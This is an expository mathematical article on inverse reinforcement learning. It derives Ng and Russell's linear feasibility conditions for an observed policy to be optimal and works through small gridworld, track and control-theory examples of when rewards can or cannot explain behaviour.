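# When an observed policy can be explained by a reward: linear feasibility conditions in inverse reinforcement learning

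## The inequalities that make an observed policy optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone specifies a reward, a number that scores each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is known and the reward is missing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, saw it as a way to teach a machine a skill from expert behaviour and to find out which reward a natural system is optimizing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit that paper with the first formal statement of the problem and relate the problem to the study of revealed preferences in economics, which also infers preferences from choices.

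Every observed behaviour is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to everything, so we learn nothing from the fact that some reward makes the behaviour optimal. The interesting question is which behaviours can also be explained without indifference. In a finite world, this question has an exact answer, because a behaviour is optimal exactly when the reward satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities.

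### States, actions and values

The standard setting is the finite Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities $P_a(s,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a discount factor $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so nothing about the earlier history matters. The reward may be a state reward $r(s)$, which depends only on where the agent is, or an action reward $r(s,a)$, which depends also on what it does there. (Some papers let the reward depend on the next state too. As Skalse and Abate point out, averaging over the next state turns such a reward into an action reward with the same values, though only for one fixed set of transition probabilities.)

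A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. For now, take a policy that picks a single action $\pi(s)$ in each state. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, and the value function $V(s)$ is the expected sum of these discounted rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. With state rewards it satisfies a recursion:

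$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{\pi(s)}(s,s')\,V(s').$$

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the gain from taking $a$ once instead of following $\pi$ from the start. It is zero when $a$ is the action $\pi$ takes in $s$.

A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state. Checking this head-on looks hopeless, since with $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $k^n$ policies of the one-action-per-state kind, but it is enough to check single departures. Suppose no action in any state has a positive advantage. Then $V(s)$ is the largest of the action values in every state, which is precisely Bellman's optimality equation. That equation has only one solution, the value function of an optimal policy, so $V$ is that function and $\pi$ is optimal. In the other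 direction, suppose some action $a$ has a positive advantage in some state $s$. A policy that always takes $a$ there and copies $\pi$ everywhere else earns more from $s$ and no less from any other state, so $\pi$ was not optimal. The condition for optimality is therefore

$$Q(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every action } a,$$

and it holds for state rewards and action rewards alike.

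Some authors call a policy optimal when it earns the highest return from a given starting distribution. This is a weaker condition than the inequalities here, which apply in every state, visited or not. Skalse and Abate note that a policy can earn the highest return while choosing badly in states it never visits.

### From optimality to linear inequalities

In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the whole policy, but not the reward. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes the feasible reward set as "the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimizing", which for an optimal expert means all rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines this set as all rewards for which the policy's advantages are nowhere positive.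 A few lines of algebra show that both definitions give linear conditions on $r$, even though $Q$ and $V$ depend on the unknown reward.

Take state rewards, and let $P_\pi$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ holds the transition probabilities of the observed action $\pi(s)$. With $V$ and $r$ as column vectors, the recursion becomes $V = r + \gamma P_\pi V$. Moving one term across gives $(I - \gamma P_\pi)V = r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and hence

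$$V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r.$$

The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. It equals the convergent sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, whose terms give the discounted probabilities of being in each state after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on under the policy. So $V$ is a linear function of $r$.

Next, write out the optimality condition for a state $s$ and a rival action $a$:

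$$r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{\pi(s)}(s,s')V(s') \;\ge\; r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')V(s').$$

The agent collects $r(s)$ whatever it does, so the term stands on both sides and drops out. (This cancellation is the one real idea in the proof, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, builds the whole derivation on it.) Divide by $\gamma$, collect the inequalities for all states, and what remains is

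$$(P_\pi - P_a)V \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where the sign applies to each entry of the vector. In words, the observed action must lead to states that are worth at least as much, on average, as the states any rival action leads to. Putting in the formula for $V$ gives the condition in terms of the reward itself:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

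This is Ng and Russell's theorem. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* is a gentle introduction to it. For $n$ states and $k$ actions, the theorem gives $n(k-1)$ inequalities in $n$ unknowns.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2012) state the theorem with a strict $>$ and then remark that $r = 0$ satisfies it. The zero reward satisfies only the weak version, so the strict sign must be a mistake. The mistake matters because the weak system always has a solution, while the strict system often has none.

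Given the policy and its value function, the equation $(I - \gamma P_\pi)V = r$ determines the state reward, so each $V$ corresponds to exactly one $r$. Instead of searching for a reward, one can therefore search for a value function that satisfies $(P_\pi - P_a)V \ge 0$ and then compute the reward from it. This method is much better for hand calculations. The inequalities require no matrix inverse, and the discount factor enters only when $r$ is computed from $V$.

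With action rewards the convenient cancellation fails, because the two sides now contain different immediate rewards. The condition becomes

$$r(s,\pi(s)) - r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bigl(P_{\pi(s)}(s,s') - P_a(s,s')\bigr)V(s') \;\ge\; 0,$$

with $V$ computed from the rewards of the observed actions only. It is still linear in the reward. But $V$ no longer determines $r$, since the reward of an action the policy never takes has no effect on $V$, and this slack makes action rewards far more accommodating than state rewards.

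### A world with two states

The smallest useful example has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and "switch" moves it to the other state, both with certainty. Under the observed policy, the agent stays in state 1 and switches in state 2. We want to know which state rewards make this policy optimal.

In both states, the observed action leads to state 1 and the rival leads to state 2, so the two value comparisons give the same inequality, $V(1) \ge V(2)$.

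Now translate it into rewards. An agent in state 1 collects $r(1)$ forever, so $V(1) = r(1)/(1-\gamma)$. An agent in state 2 collects $r(2)$ once and then lives in state 1, so $V(2) = r(2) + \gamma V(1)$. Subtracting,

$$V(1) - V(2) = (1-\gamma)V(1) - r(2) = r(1) - r(2).$$

The policy is optimal exactly when $r(1) \ge r(2)$, whatever the discount factor. This matches what we would expect of an agent that always goes to state 1.

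With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward $r = (1, 0)$ gives the policy values $V = (10, 9)$. In state 1, the policy's action of staying is worth 10, while switching is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. In state 2, the policy's action of switching is worth 9, while staying is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. Both alternatives have an advantage of $-0.9$, so the policy is strictly optimal. The reversed reward $r = (0, 1)$ gives the same policy values $V = (0, 1)$. The agent in state 1 would then gain 0.9 by switching once, so the policy is not optimal. With $r = (5, 5)$, both states are worth 50 and all actions tie.

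We can just as easily compute a reward from any values $V$ with $V(1) \ge V(2)$. For $V = (10, 9)$ again, $\gamma = 0.9$ gives $r(1) = 10 - 9 = 1$ and $r(2) = 9 - 9 = 0$, while $\gamma = 0.5$ gives the reward $(5, 4)$.

### The cone and the trivial rewards inside it

The feasible reward set of the two-state example, plotted with axes $r(1)$ and $r(2)$, is the half-plane on and below the diagonal. In general, the feasible set is a convex cone. Each inequality is linear with zero on the right-hand side, so if two rewards satisfy the inequalities, their sum and any non-negative multiple of either do too. The cone contains the origin, extends to infinity, and has one flat face for each inequality that the others do not imply.

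Every constant reward, including zero, belongs to the cone for every policy. If $r(s) = c$ in every state, every state has value $c/(1-\gamma)$. The rows of $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ each sum to 1, so both actions lead to the same expected value, and each inequality becomes $0 \ge 0$. The cone therefore always contains the line of constant rewards, which is the diagonal in the example, and a feasible reward remains feasible when the same constant is added in every state.

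The Gradient calls rewards like the zero reward "just silly", which is fair, but they can't be ruled out as false. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward is not constant. The paper also gives an argument for treating constant rewards separately. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent to what it does, so it may act exactly like an agent with a definite goal. An algorithm guaranteed to recognize indifference would then have to report it for both agents, and would be wrong about the one with the goal. The paper's definition of successful identification therefore accepts any output when the true reward is constant.

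Some rewards that are not constant also carry no information. Skalse and Abate call a reward trivial if all policies earn the same return under it, as they do under a constant reward. They assume that every state is reachable under some policy, so under a trivial reward every policy is optimal and all the inequalities hold as equalities. Suppose we add to the two-state world an entrance, state 0, where both actions lead to state 1 and to which no action leads back. A reward that gives the agent 7 in state 0 and nothing elsewhere is not constant, but it is trivial, because every agent that starts in state 0 collects the 7 exactly once whatever it does.

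The number of non-constant trivial rewards depends on the class of rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that they always exist when the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Potential shaping produces them by assigning a value to each state and adding to the reward the difference between the current state's value and the discounted value of its successor. A reward that depends only on the state is more restricted. It is trivial exactly when, in each state, all available actions lead to the same expected value. In the plain two-state world, without the entrance, this condition forces $V(1) = V(2)$, so only constant rewards are trivial.

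Trivial rewards form a linear subspace, because any sum or multiple of them, including a negative multiple, is also trivial. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses this fact for rewards that are trivial on a finite set of policies. For state rewards, the subspace consists of every reward R for which both R and −R are in the cone. Since all policies are equally good under a trivial reward, the subspace depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, not on the observed policy. Any information the policy carries about the reward is therefore in directions outside this subspace.

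More recent work often describes the cone through occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair, and the return is the sum over all pairs of reward times frequency. Let $d_e$ be the occupancy measure of the observed policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) collects all rewards $r$ with $r^\top(d_e - d) \ge 0$ for every achievable occupancy measure $d$, which means that none gives a higher return than $d_e$. This set is the normal cone at $d_e$ to the set of achievable occupancy measures. It agrees with the inequalities above except at states the observed policy never visits, where bad choices do not lower the return.

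The same paper then requires the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, which removes the ambiguity of scale and excludes the zero reward. Every reward still has an equivalent that meets these requirements, because one can add a constant to make it positive and then rescale it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) includes constant shifts among the transformations that preserve the optimal policies. However, a trivial reward still meets all the conditions for every policy if it gives each state-action pair the same positive amount, with a total of 1, so a non-empty set of normalized feasible rewards is no evidence that the behaviour has an interesting explanation.

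### Weak and strict explanations, and what "empty" can mean

A reward weakly rationalizes a policy if it makes the observed action in every state at least as good as every alternative. It strictly rationalizes the policy if the observed action is better than every alternative. In the two-state world $r(1) \ge r(2)$ gives the weak kind and $r(1) > r(2)$ the strict kind, and the boundary between them is the line of constants. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out the matching conditions for problems with a fixed number of steps: advantages of zero for the actions the expert plays, at most zero for the others, and strictly below zero for the others if the policy is to be the only optimal one. (That last claim needs a policy with one action per state. If an expert mixes two actions, both must be optimal, and then so is every other mixture of the two.)

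A non-trivial reward need not be strict. For example, the two-state agent could have a third action, "wait", with the same effect as "stay". Under every state reward, waiting in state 1 would then be as good as staying there, so no state reward would strictly rationalize the policy. But $r = (1, 0)$ would still be non-trivial, because it makes staying in state 2 suboptimal.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort inverse problems with state rewards by this kind of difference. They write each inequality as $F \cdot r \ge 0$, where $F$ is a vector. For the two-state policy, both inequalities give the same vector, $(1, -1)$. A reward $r$ is a solution if every vector lies on the plane through the origin perpendicular to $r$ or on the side $r$ points toward. If the convex hull of the vectors (the smallest convex shape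 that contains them) does not contain the origin, a strict solution exists. If the origin lies on the hull's boundary, there are solutions but no strict ones. If the origin lies in the interior, they conclude that no nonzero reward makes the policy optimal.

The last conclusion is false as stated, because nonzero constant rewards always solve the system. They do so because the entries of each vector $F$ sum to zero. This also means that all the vectors lie in a subspace with one dimension fewer than the number of states, and a shape in that subspace has no interior in the full space. The classification holds if "interior" is measured within the subspace and "no nonzero reward" is corrected to "no non-constant reward". The classification also assumes that none of the vectors is zero, which excludes duplicated actions like "wait".

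The correction matters because people say that a feasible reward set is "empty" and mean quite different things by it. Four claims need keeping apart:

- No solution at all. For the basic system this never happens, as the zero reward always solves it. It can happen once someone adds a further demand, for example that $r(2)$ exceed $r(1)$ by at least 1 in the two-state world.
- No non-constant solution. Only the constants make the policy optimal.
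- No non-trivial solution. Every reward that makes the policy optimal makes all other policies optimal too.
- No strict solution. Under every reward that makes the policy optimal, some alternative action in some state is just as good as the observed one.

Each claim implies the one below it but not the one above it. The "wait" action shows that a policy can have a non-trivial solution without having a strict one. A policy can also have non-constant solutions that are all trivial. This happens if we add an entrance, like state 0 earlier, to any world in which only constant rewards rationalize the policy, because the reward for standing in the entrance can then take any value.

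## Ng and Russell's gridworld and mountain car: the first linear programs

Besides zero and the constants, the feasible set of a policy often contains a great many other rewards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this surplus degeneracy and treats it as the key issue in every version of the problem. Ng and Russell proposed a rule of thumb for choosing: take the feasible reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from its rivals. A linear program can find that reward. (A linear program maximizes a linear function under linear inequalities, and standard software solves even large ones reliably.)

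### The program for a table of rewards

Suppose each state has its own unknown reward, as in a table. Write the gap between the observed action and a rival action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \bigl(P_{\pi(s)}(s,s') - P_a(s,s')\bigr)V(s').$$

The policy is optimal when no gap is negative. The program is

$$\text{maximize} \quad \sum_s \min_{a \neq \pi(s)} g(s,a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |r(s)|$$

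$$\text{subject to} \quad g(s,a) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } s \text{ and } a \neq \pi(s), \qquad |r(s)| \le r_{\max} \ \text{ for all } s.$$

Here $V$ is shorthand for $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r$, so the rewards are the only unknowns. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) write out the program in this form in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* and provide code that solves it.

The first term adds up, over all states, the gap between the observed action and the next best one. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey, describes this quantity as a difference in action values, which for state rewards is $\gamma$ times the gap. The feasible set is a cone, so without the bound $r_{\max}$ any positive sum could be made arbitrarily large by scaling up the rewards. The last term, the L1 penalty, subtracts $\lambda$ for each unit of reward, positive or negative. According to The Gradient,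 it favours rewards that are nonzero in only a few states.

The minimum and the absolute value are not linear, but a standard reformulation replaces them with two extra unknowns for each state, $t_s$ and $u_s$. The linear program maximizes $\sum_s t_s - \lambda \sum_s u_s$ subject to $t_s \le g(s,a)$ for every rival $a$, $u_s \ge r(s)$, and $u_s \ge -r(s)$. At the optimum, $t_s$ equals the smallest gap and, if $\lambda$ is positive, $u_s$ equals $|r(s)|$.

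The two-state world shows what the program does. The agent stays in state 1 and switches in state 2, and both gaps equal $r(1) - r(2)$. With $r_{\max} = 1$ the objective is

$$2\bigl(r(1) - r(2)\bigr) - \lambda\bigl(|r(1)| + |r(2)|\bigr).$$

For any $\lambda$ below 2 the optimum is $r = (1, -1)$, and for any $\lambda$ above 2 it is $r = (0, 0)$. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general, and they suggest setting $\lambda$ just below it to find the simplest reward that still explains something. Where the summed gap has a gradient at $r = 0$, the threshold is the gradient's largest entry in absolute value, which is 2 here.

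The answer gives state 2 a negative reward, although $(1, 0)$ explains the behaviour equally well. The negative value comes from the bound, which allows rewards down to $-1$. If we restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, the same program returns $(1, 0)$. The behaviour implies only that $r(1) \ge r(2)$, and the rest of the answer comes from the heuristics.

### The 5-by-5 grid

The first experiment used a grid of 25 squares. The agent starts in the lower left corner and travels to the upper right corner, which is absorbing, so no action leads out of it. The four actions are moves in the compass directions, and each has a 30% chance of sending the agent in a random direction instead. The true reward is nonzero in only one square. The linear program takes the transition probabilities and the optimal policy as input and solves for the reward, subject to 75 inequalities in 25 unknowns.

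The linear program recovers a reward close to the true one. As the penalty coefficient rises, the recovered reward becomes simpler, which is consistent with the true reward's single rewarded square. Shaz-5 repeated the experiment in the code repository *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and also obtained a reward close to the true one.

This success is not guaranteed, because the summed-gap heuristic and the L1 penalty are both guesses about what rewards tend to look like. Suppose the reward is in the goal corner. The grid is symmetric about the diagonal from the start to the goal, so under the true reward moving up and moving right are equally good on all four diagonal squares before the goal. The observed policy picks one of the two moves on each. The true reward therefore adds nothing to the summed gap on these squares, while a slightly lopsided reward that breaks the ties in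 the policy's favour adds a positive amount. The heuristic can thus move the answer away from the true reward, and the L1 penalty moves it back toward a single rewarded square.

All actions in the goal square have the same effect, so they tie under every state reward. The grid policy therefore has no strict solution in the sense of the previous section, even though a sensible reward produced it.

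Zhu and colleagues ran the program on a 16 by 16 grid with five actions (the fifth is to stay) and a 10% chance of a random move. With $\lambda = 2$ and $r_{\max} = 100$, it took 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 would mean they were proportional. Adding a constant to a reward changes this similarity without changing which policies are optimal, so it is an imperfect measure of how well the program recovered the reward.

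Ng and Russell also computed an optimal policy for the recovered reward, and it agreed with the true policy in 94% of the states. The disagreement in the other 6% is probably due to ties or numerical error, because the constraints force the observed policy to be optimal under the recovered reward. If ties are the cause, then in about 15 of the 256 squares some other action was exactly as good as the observed one, and the solver happened to choose it.

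### What an answer of zero means

The program is always feasible because the zero reward satisfies every constraint. The zero reward also gives the objective the value 0, so the optimum is never negative. The software therefore returns a reward for every policy, so an error message won't reveal that a policy has no explanation.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the original program is always feasible, because $r = 0$ satisfies its constraints. They warn that the program is likely to return this reward for an expert whose behaviour strongly conflicts with optimality, for example one that alternates between incompatible subgoals. This proof contradicts their introduction, where they write that the program would be infeasible for such an expert.

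If $\lambda$ is above the threshold, a zero reward is no evidence about the policy, because the penalty outweighs the gaps. The two-state agent's policy has an obvious explanation, yet the program returns a zero reward at $\lambda = 3$. To learn about the policy, one has to set $\lambda = 0$ and look at the value of the objective rather than the reward, since without the penalty the solver may return a constant reward instead of zero.

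With $\lambda = 0$, the objective is a sum of smallest gaps, each of which the constraints keep nonnegative. The largest possible sum is therefore zero exactly when every feasible reward has a smallest gap of zero in every state, which means that no feasible reward makes the observed action uniquely best in any state. The bound on the rewards does not change this, because a feasible reward with a positive smallest gap in some state could be rescaled to fit the bound and would make the optimum positive.

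This does not rule out non-trivial rewards. If the two-state agent also has the earlier "wait" action, which duplicates "stay", and a "hop" action, which duplicates "switch", then every smallest gap is zero and so is the optimum, even though $(1, 0)$ is still a non-trivial explanation.

A small change to the objective repairs the test. Add up all the gaps instead of only the smallest one in each state:

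$$\text{maximize} \quad \sum_s \sum_{a \neq \pi(s)} g(s,a) \quad \text{under the same constraints}.$$

If this optimum is zero, all gaps are zero under every feasible reward. All actions then tie in every state and all policies are equally good, so every feasible reward is trivial. If the optimum is positive, the solution is a non-trivial explanation. In the world with duplicates, the reward $(1, 0)$ gives a positive sum, so this version finds the explanation that the original objective misses.

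Other ways of choosing a reward have the same problem. Qiao and Beling replace the summed gap with a quadratic objective that selects the feasible reward closest to a prior guess. A constant guess, such as zero, already satisfies the weak inequalities, so the program returns it unchanged, however informative the behaviour was.

### The mountain car and rewards built from features

The second experiment uses the mountain car problem, in which a car in a valley must reach the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gather speed. The state consists of the car's position and velocity. Both are continuous, so there are infinitely many states, and a table with one reward per state is impossible.

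Ng and Russell therefore built the reward from features, fixed functions of the state that the modeller chooses in advance:

$$r(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\,\phi_i(s).$$

Only the weights $\alpha_i$ are unknown. For the car, the features were 26 equally spaced bell-shaped curves over the car's position. The reward did not depend on velocity, although the policy does.

Let $V_i$ be the value function the observed policy would have if $\phi_i$ were the reward. A policy's value function is linear in the reward, so $V = \alpha_1 V_1 + \dots + \alpha_d V_d$, and the gap in expected value between the observed action and any rival is still linear in the weights. There are still infinitely many inequalities, one for each state and rival action, so the program imposes them only on a finite sample of states.

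Features make large problems manageable, but they also restrict which rewards can be found. The rewards they can express form a linear subspace, and the feasible weights correspond to the part of that subspace inside the feasible cone. Ng and Russell recognized that this part may contain only the origin, so that zero is the only expressible reward that makes the policy optimal. This can happen even when the cone contains many other rewards that explain the policy well.

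### A policy that one feature cannot explain

A track with three positions, 0, 1 and 2, is enough to show it. The moves are left, stay and right, and an agent that tries to move past either end stays in place. The observed policy moves right from 0, stays at 1 and moves left from 2.

With a free reward for each position, explaining this is easy. From every position the observed action leads to position 1, so

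$$V(1) - V(0) = r(1) - r(0), \qquad V(1) - V(2) = r(1) - r(2).$$

The policy is optimal exactly when position 1 has the highest reward, or shares it. The reward $(0, 1, 0)$ even does so strictly.

Now suppose the only feature is the position itself, so that $r = w \cdot \text{position}$ and the rewards are $(0, w, 2w)$. At position 1, staying is at least as good as moving right only if $r(1) \ge r(2)$, or $w \ge 2w$, which gives $w \le 0$. Staying is at least as good as moving left only if $r(1) \ge r(0)$, which gives $w \ge 0$. Together these conditions force $w = 0$, so a reward that rises or falls steadily along the track cannot explain why an agent stops in the middle.

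The missing ingredient is curvature. Add the feature $(\text{position} - 1)^2$ with weight $u$, and the rewards become $(u, w, 2w + u)$. The same two comparisons now give $u \le w$ and $u \le -w$, or

$$u \le -|w|.$$

The solutions form a wedge. Taking $w = 0$ and $u = -1$ gives the reward $(-1, 0, -1)$, which penalizes distance from the middle and makes the policy strictly optimal. Taking $w = 0.5$ and $u = -1$ gives $(-1, 0.5, 0)$, which also works.

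If we had added a constant feature instead, so that $r = c + w \cdot \text{position}$, the two comparisons would still have forced $w = 0$. The set of solutions would no longer look empty, because it would contain every constant reward, but we would learn nothing more about the agent.

In a finite world, running the program again with a separate reward for each state shows whether the features are the problem. If non-trivial solutions appear, the behaviour can be explained by a reward that the features could not express. If none appear, no choice of state features will help. This check is not possible for the mountain car, because a table with a reward for every state would be infinite.

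Published experiments rarely run into this kind of empty feasible set, because the experimenters usually generate the expert's policy from a reward that the features can express. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Abbeel and Ng (2004) divided grids of 128 by 128 squares into 64 blocks of 16 by 16, with one feature for each block. They drew random weights for the blocks and computed the optimal policy for the resulting reward, so the true reward was guaranteed to be feasible. There is no such guarantee when the expert is a person or an animal, and Qiao and Beling doubt that a linear combination of features is a reasonable assumption for many practical problems.

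Abbeel and Ng had less reason to worry that the features might not express the true reward, because they wanted to imitate the expert, not explain its behavior. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose discounted feature totals match the expert's. The imitator's loss is at most proportional to the largest difference, in any state, between the true reward and the nearest reward the features can express. A small error in the features therefore reduces performance only slightly, but it can leave the feasibility problem with no solution except zero.

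The loss can still be large when the features are poor. Start the track agent at position 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$. The expert stays there, and its discounted total of positions is 10. An imitator could flip a fair coin once, then move to 0 or 2 and stay there. Its total is 1 if it moves to 0 and $1 + 2 \times 9 = 19$ if it moves to 2, so its average is also 10. The imitator matches the expert exactly on position, the only feature, but under the reward $(0, 1, 0)$ the expert earns 10 and the imitator earns 1.

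### Replacing the constraints with a penalty

Hard constraints are a poor fit for the mountain car. Suppose the true reward is a constant penalty for every moment before the car reaches the top. This reward is a step function of position, which a sum of smooth bumps can only approximate. In states where two actions are nearly equally good, a small error in the reward can reverse their order, and violating a single constraint is enough to rule the reward out.

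Ng and Russell's solution was to drop the constraints $g(s,a) \ge 0$ and to charge for violations in the objective. They scored each gap with the function

$$p(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0, \\ 2x & \text{if } x < 0, \end{cases}$$

and maximized, over weights with $|\alpha_i| \le 1$, the sum over the sampled states of the smallest $p(g(s,a))$ among the rivals. A gap in the right direction earns its size and a gap in the wrong direction costs twice its size. The factor 2 is a heuristic choice. Since $p(x)$ is the smaller of $x$ and $2x$, the problem remains a linear program. It is enough to require both $t_s \le g(s,a)$ and $t_s \le 2g(s,a)$.

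On the three-position track, the best weight is still zero with the penalty. If $w > 0$, moving right from position 0 is correct and contributes $w$ to the total. Position 1 contributes $-2w$ because moving right would be better than staying, and position 2 contributes $-2w$ because staying would be better than moving left. The total is $-3w$. By symmetry, a negative $w$ gives $-3|w|$.

A longer track gives a different result. Let the positions run from 0 to 4 and let the observed agent walk to 3 and stay there. With the single feature "position", the hard constraints again force $w = 0$, by the same comparison of staying with moving left and right, this time at position 3. Now use the penalty, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 1$:

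| Position | Observed move | Smallest gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 1 | right | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | stay | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | left | −1 | −2 |

The total is 1.61, so $w = 1$ beats $w = 0$, and the program returns a reward that increases with position. An agent with this reward would walk to 4, but the observed agent stops at 3. The observed policy is therefore not optimal under the returned reward, which fits three of the five states.

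For many purposes this is a better answer than zero. "The agent likes to be far to the right" is roughly true, and it is useful if the stop at 3 was a slip. But the result no longer belongs to the feasible reward set, and nothing in the output announces this. Anyone who uses the penalized program to decide whether a policy has an explanation must check the signs of the gaps afterwards. (Later methods declare in advance how suboptimal the expert may be, which gives a violation a definite meaning.)

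### Kalman's question about linear feedback

Control theorists had met behaviour that a restricted class of objectives cannot explain long before. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) places Ng and Russell in a line of work that begins with Rudolf Kalman. In 1964 Kalman studied linear systems, whose state $x$ changes at the rate $Ax + bu$ under a control input $u$, and feedback laws $u = -kx$ that drive the state to zero. As *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) recounts, he asked whether every such stabilizing law is optimal for some meaningful cost, meaning the sum of a positive quadratic charge for the state and another for the control. The answer was no. For a single input, his condition is that

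$$\bigl|1 + k(i\omega I - A)^{-1}b\bigr| \ge 1 \quad \text{for every real frequency } \omega,$$

which says roughly that the feedback must not amplify disturbances at any frequency. Take a one-dimensional system in which $x$ changes at the rate $x + u$. The feedback $u = -kx$ stabilizes it whenever $k > 1$. For the cost $qx^2 + u^2$, added up over time, the standard optimality equation gives $q = k^2 - 2k$, which is positive only if $k > 2$. A gain of 1.5 stabilizes the system, but it would require $q = -0.75$, a payment for being away from the target.

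As on the track, a richer class removes the obstacle. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) allowed the cost to include a term in the product of state and control. They showed that every linear system with nondynamic feedback, in which the control depends only on the current state, is then optimal for some quadratic cost. The gain of 1.5, for example, is optimal for the cost $(u + x)^2 + x^2/4$. With $v = u + x$, the state changes at the rate $v$, the cost is $v^2 + x^2/4$, and the best choice is $v = -x/2$, which gives $u = -1.5x$. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves a similar result in discrete time, where every stabilizing linear feedback is optimal for some positive-definite quadratic cost on state and control together.

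## A policy that travels in a circle, with rewards on states

On the three-position track, the problem came from the feature, and allowing a separate reward for each position fixed it. However, some policies are optimal only under constant rewards, even when each state's reward can take any value. Two of the policies in the two-state world are of this kind.

### Four policies in two states

With two states and two actions, there are four policies that pick one action per state, and each state contributes one inequality.

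| Policy | Inequality in state 1 | Inequality in state 2 | Feasible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always to 1 (stay in 1, switch in 2) | V(1) ≥ V(2) | V(1) ≥ V(2) | r(1) ≥ r(2) |
| Always to 2 (switch in 1, stay in 2) | V(2) ≥ V(1) | V(2) ≥ V(1) | r(2) ≥ r(1) |
| Always stay | V(1) ≥ V(2) | V(2) ≥ V(1) | r(1) = r(2) |
| Always switch | V(2) ≥ V(1) | V(1) ≥ V(2) | r(1) = r(2) |

For "always stay" and "always switch", the two inequalities together require each state's value to be at least the other's, so both states have the same value $v$. The reward is then the same constant, $v - \gamma v$, in both states.

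The non-constant reward $r = (1, 0)$ does not make always switching optimal when $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that always switches collects 1 every other step, so $V(1) = 1/(1 - 0.81) \approx 5.26$ and $V(2) \approx 4.74$. Staying in state 1 once before resuming the switching yields $1 + 0.9 \times 5.26 \approx 5.74$, which is more than the 5.26 from switching immediately. Under the reward $(0, 1)$, staying once in state 2 is better than switching for the same reason.

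A state reward can explain "always stay" only if it gives both states the same reward, because staying in state 1 requires state 1 to be at least as good as state 2, and staying in state 2 requires the reverse. A penalty for moving would be a sensible explanation, but it would apply to an action, and a state reward depends only on the state.

### Three cities and the option to stay

A longer loop works the same way. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a blog post, a traveller goes from San Francisco to San Jose, from there to Berkeley, and from Berkeley back to San Francisco, and pays \$50 for each leg. Leave the money out for now. Write F, J and B for the three cities, and suppose that in each of them the traveller can either move on or stay put. Moving on is optimal when

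$$V(J) \ge V(F), \qquad V(B) \ge V(J), \qquad V(F) \ge V(B).$$

Together, these inequalities give $V(F) \le V(J) \le V(B) \le V(F)$, so all three values are equal and the reward is constant. Extra roads would not make a non-constant reward feasible, since each further action only adds inequalities.

The three-city result holds in any finite world where staying put is possible in every state, for any policy that can get from each state to every other, even if the outcomes of moves are uncertain. The policy leaves the state with the highest value when it could have stayed, so that state's successors must be worth at least as much on average. None can be worth more, so they all have the highest value too. The same argument applies to their successors, and eventually to every state, so all states have the same value. Rewards on places alone therefore can't explain a guard's endless patrol if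 the guard's position is the whole state and the guard could have stood still.

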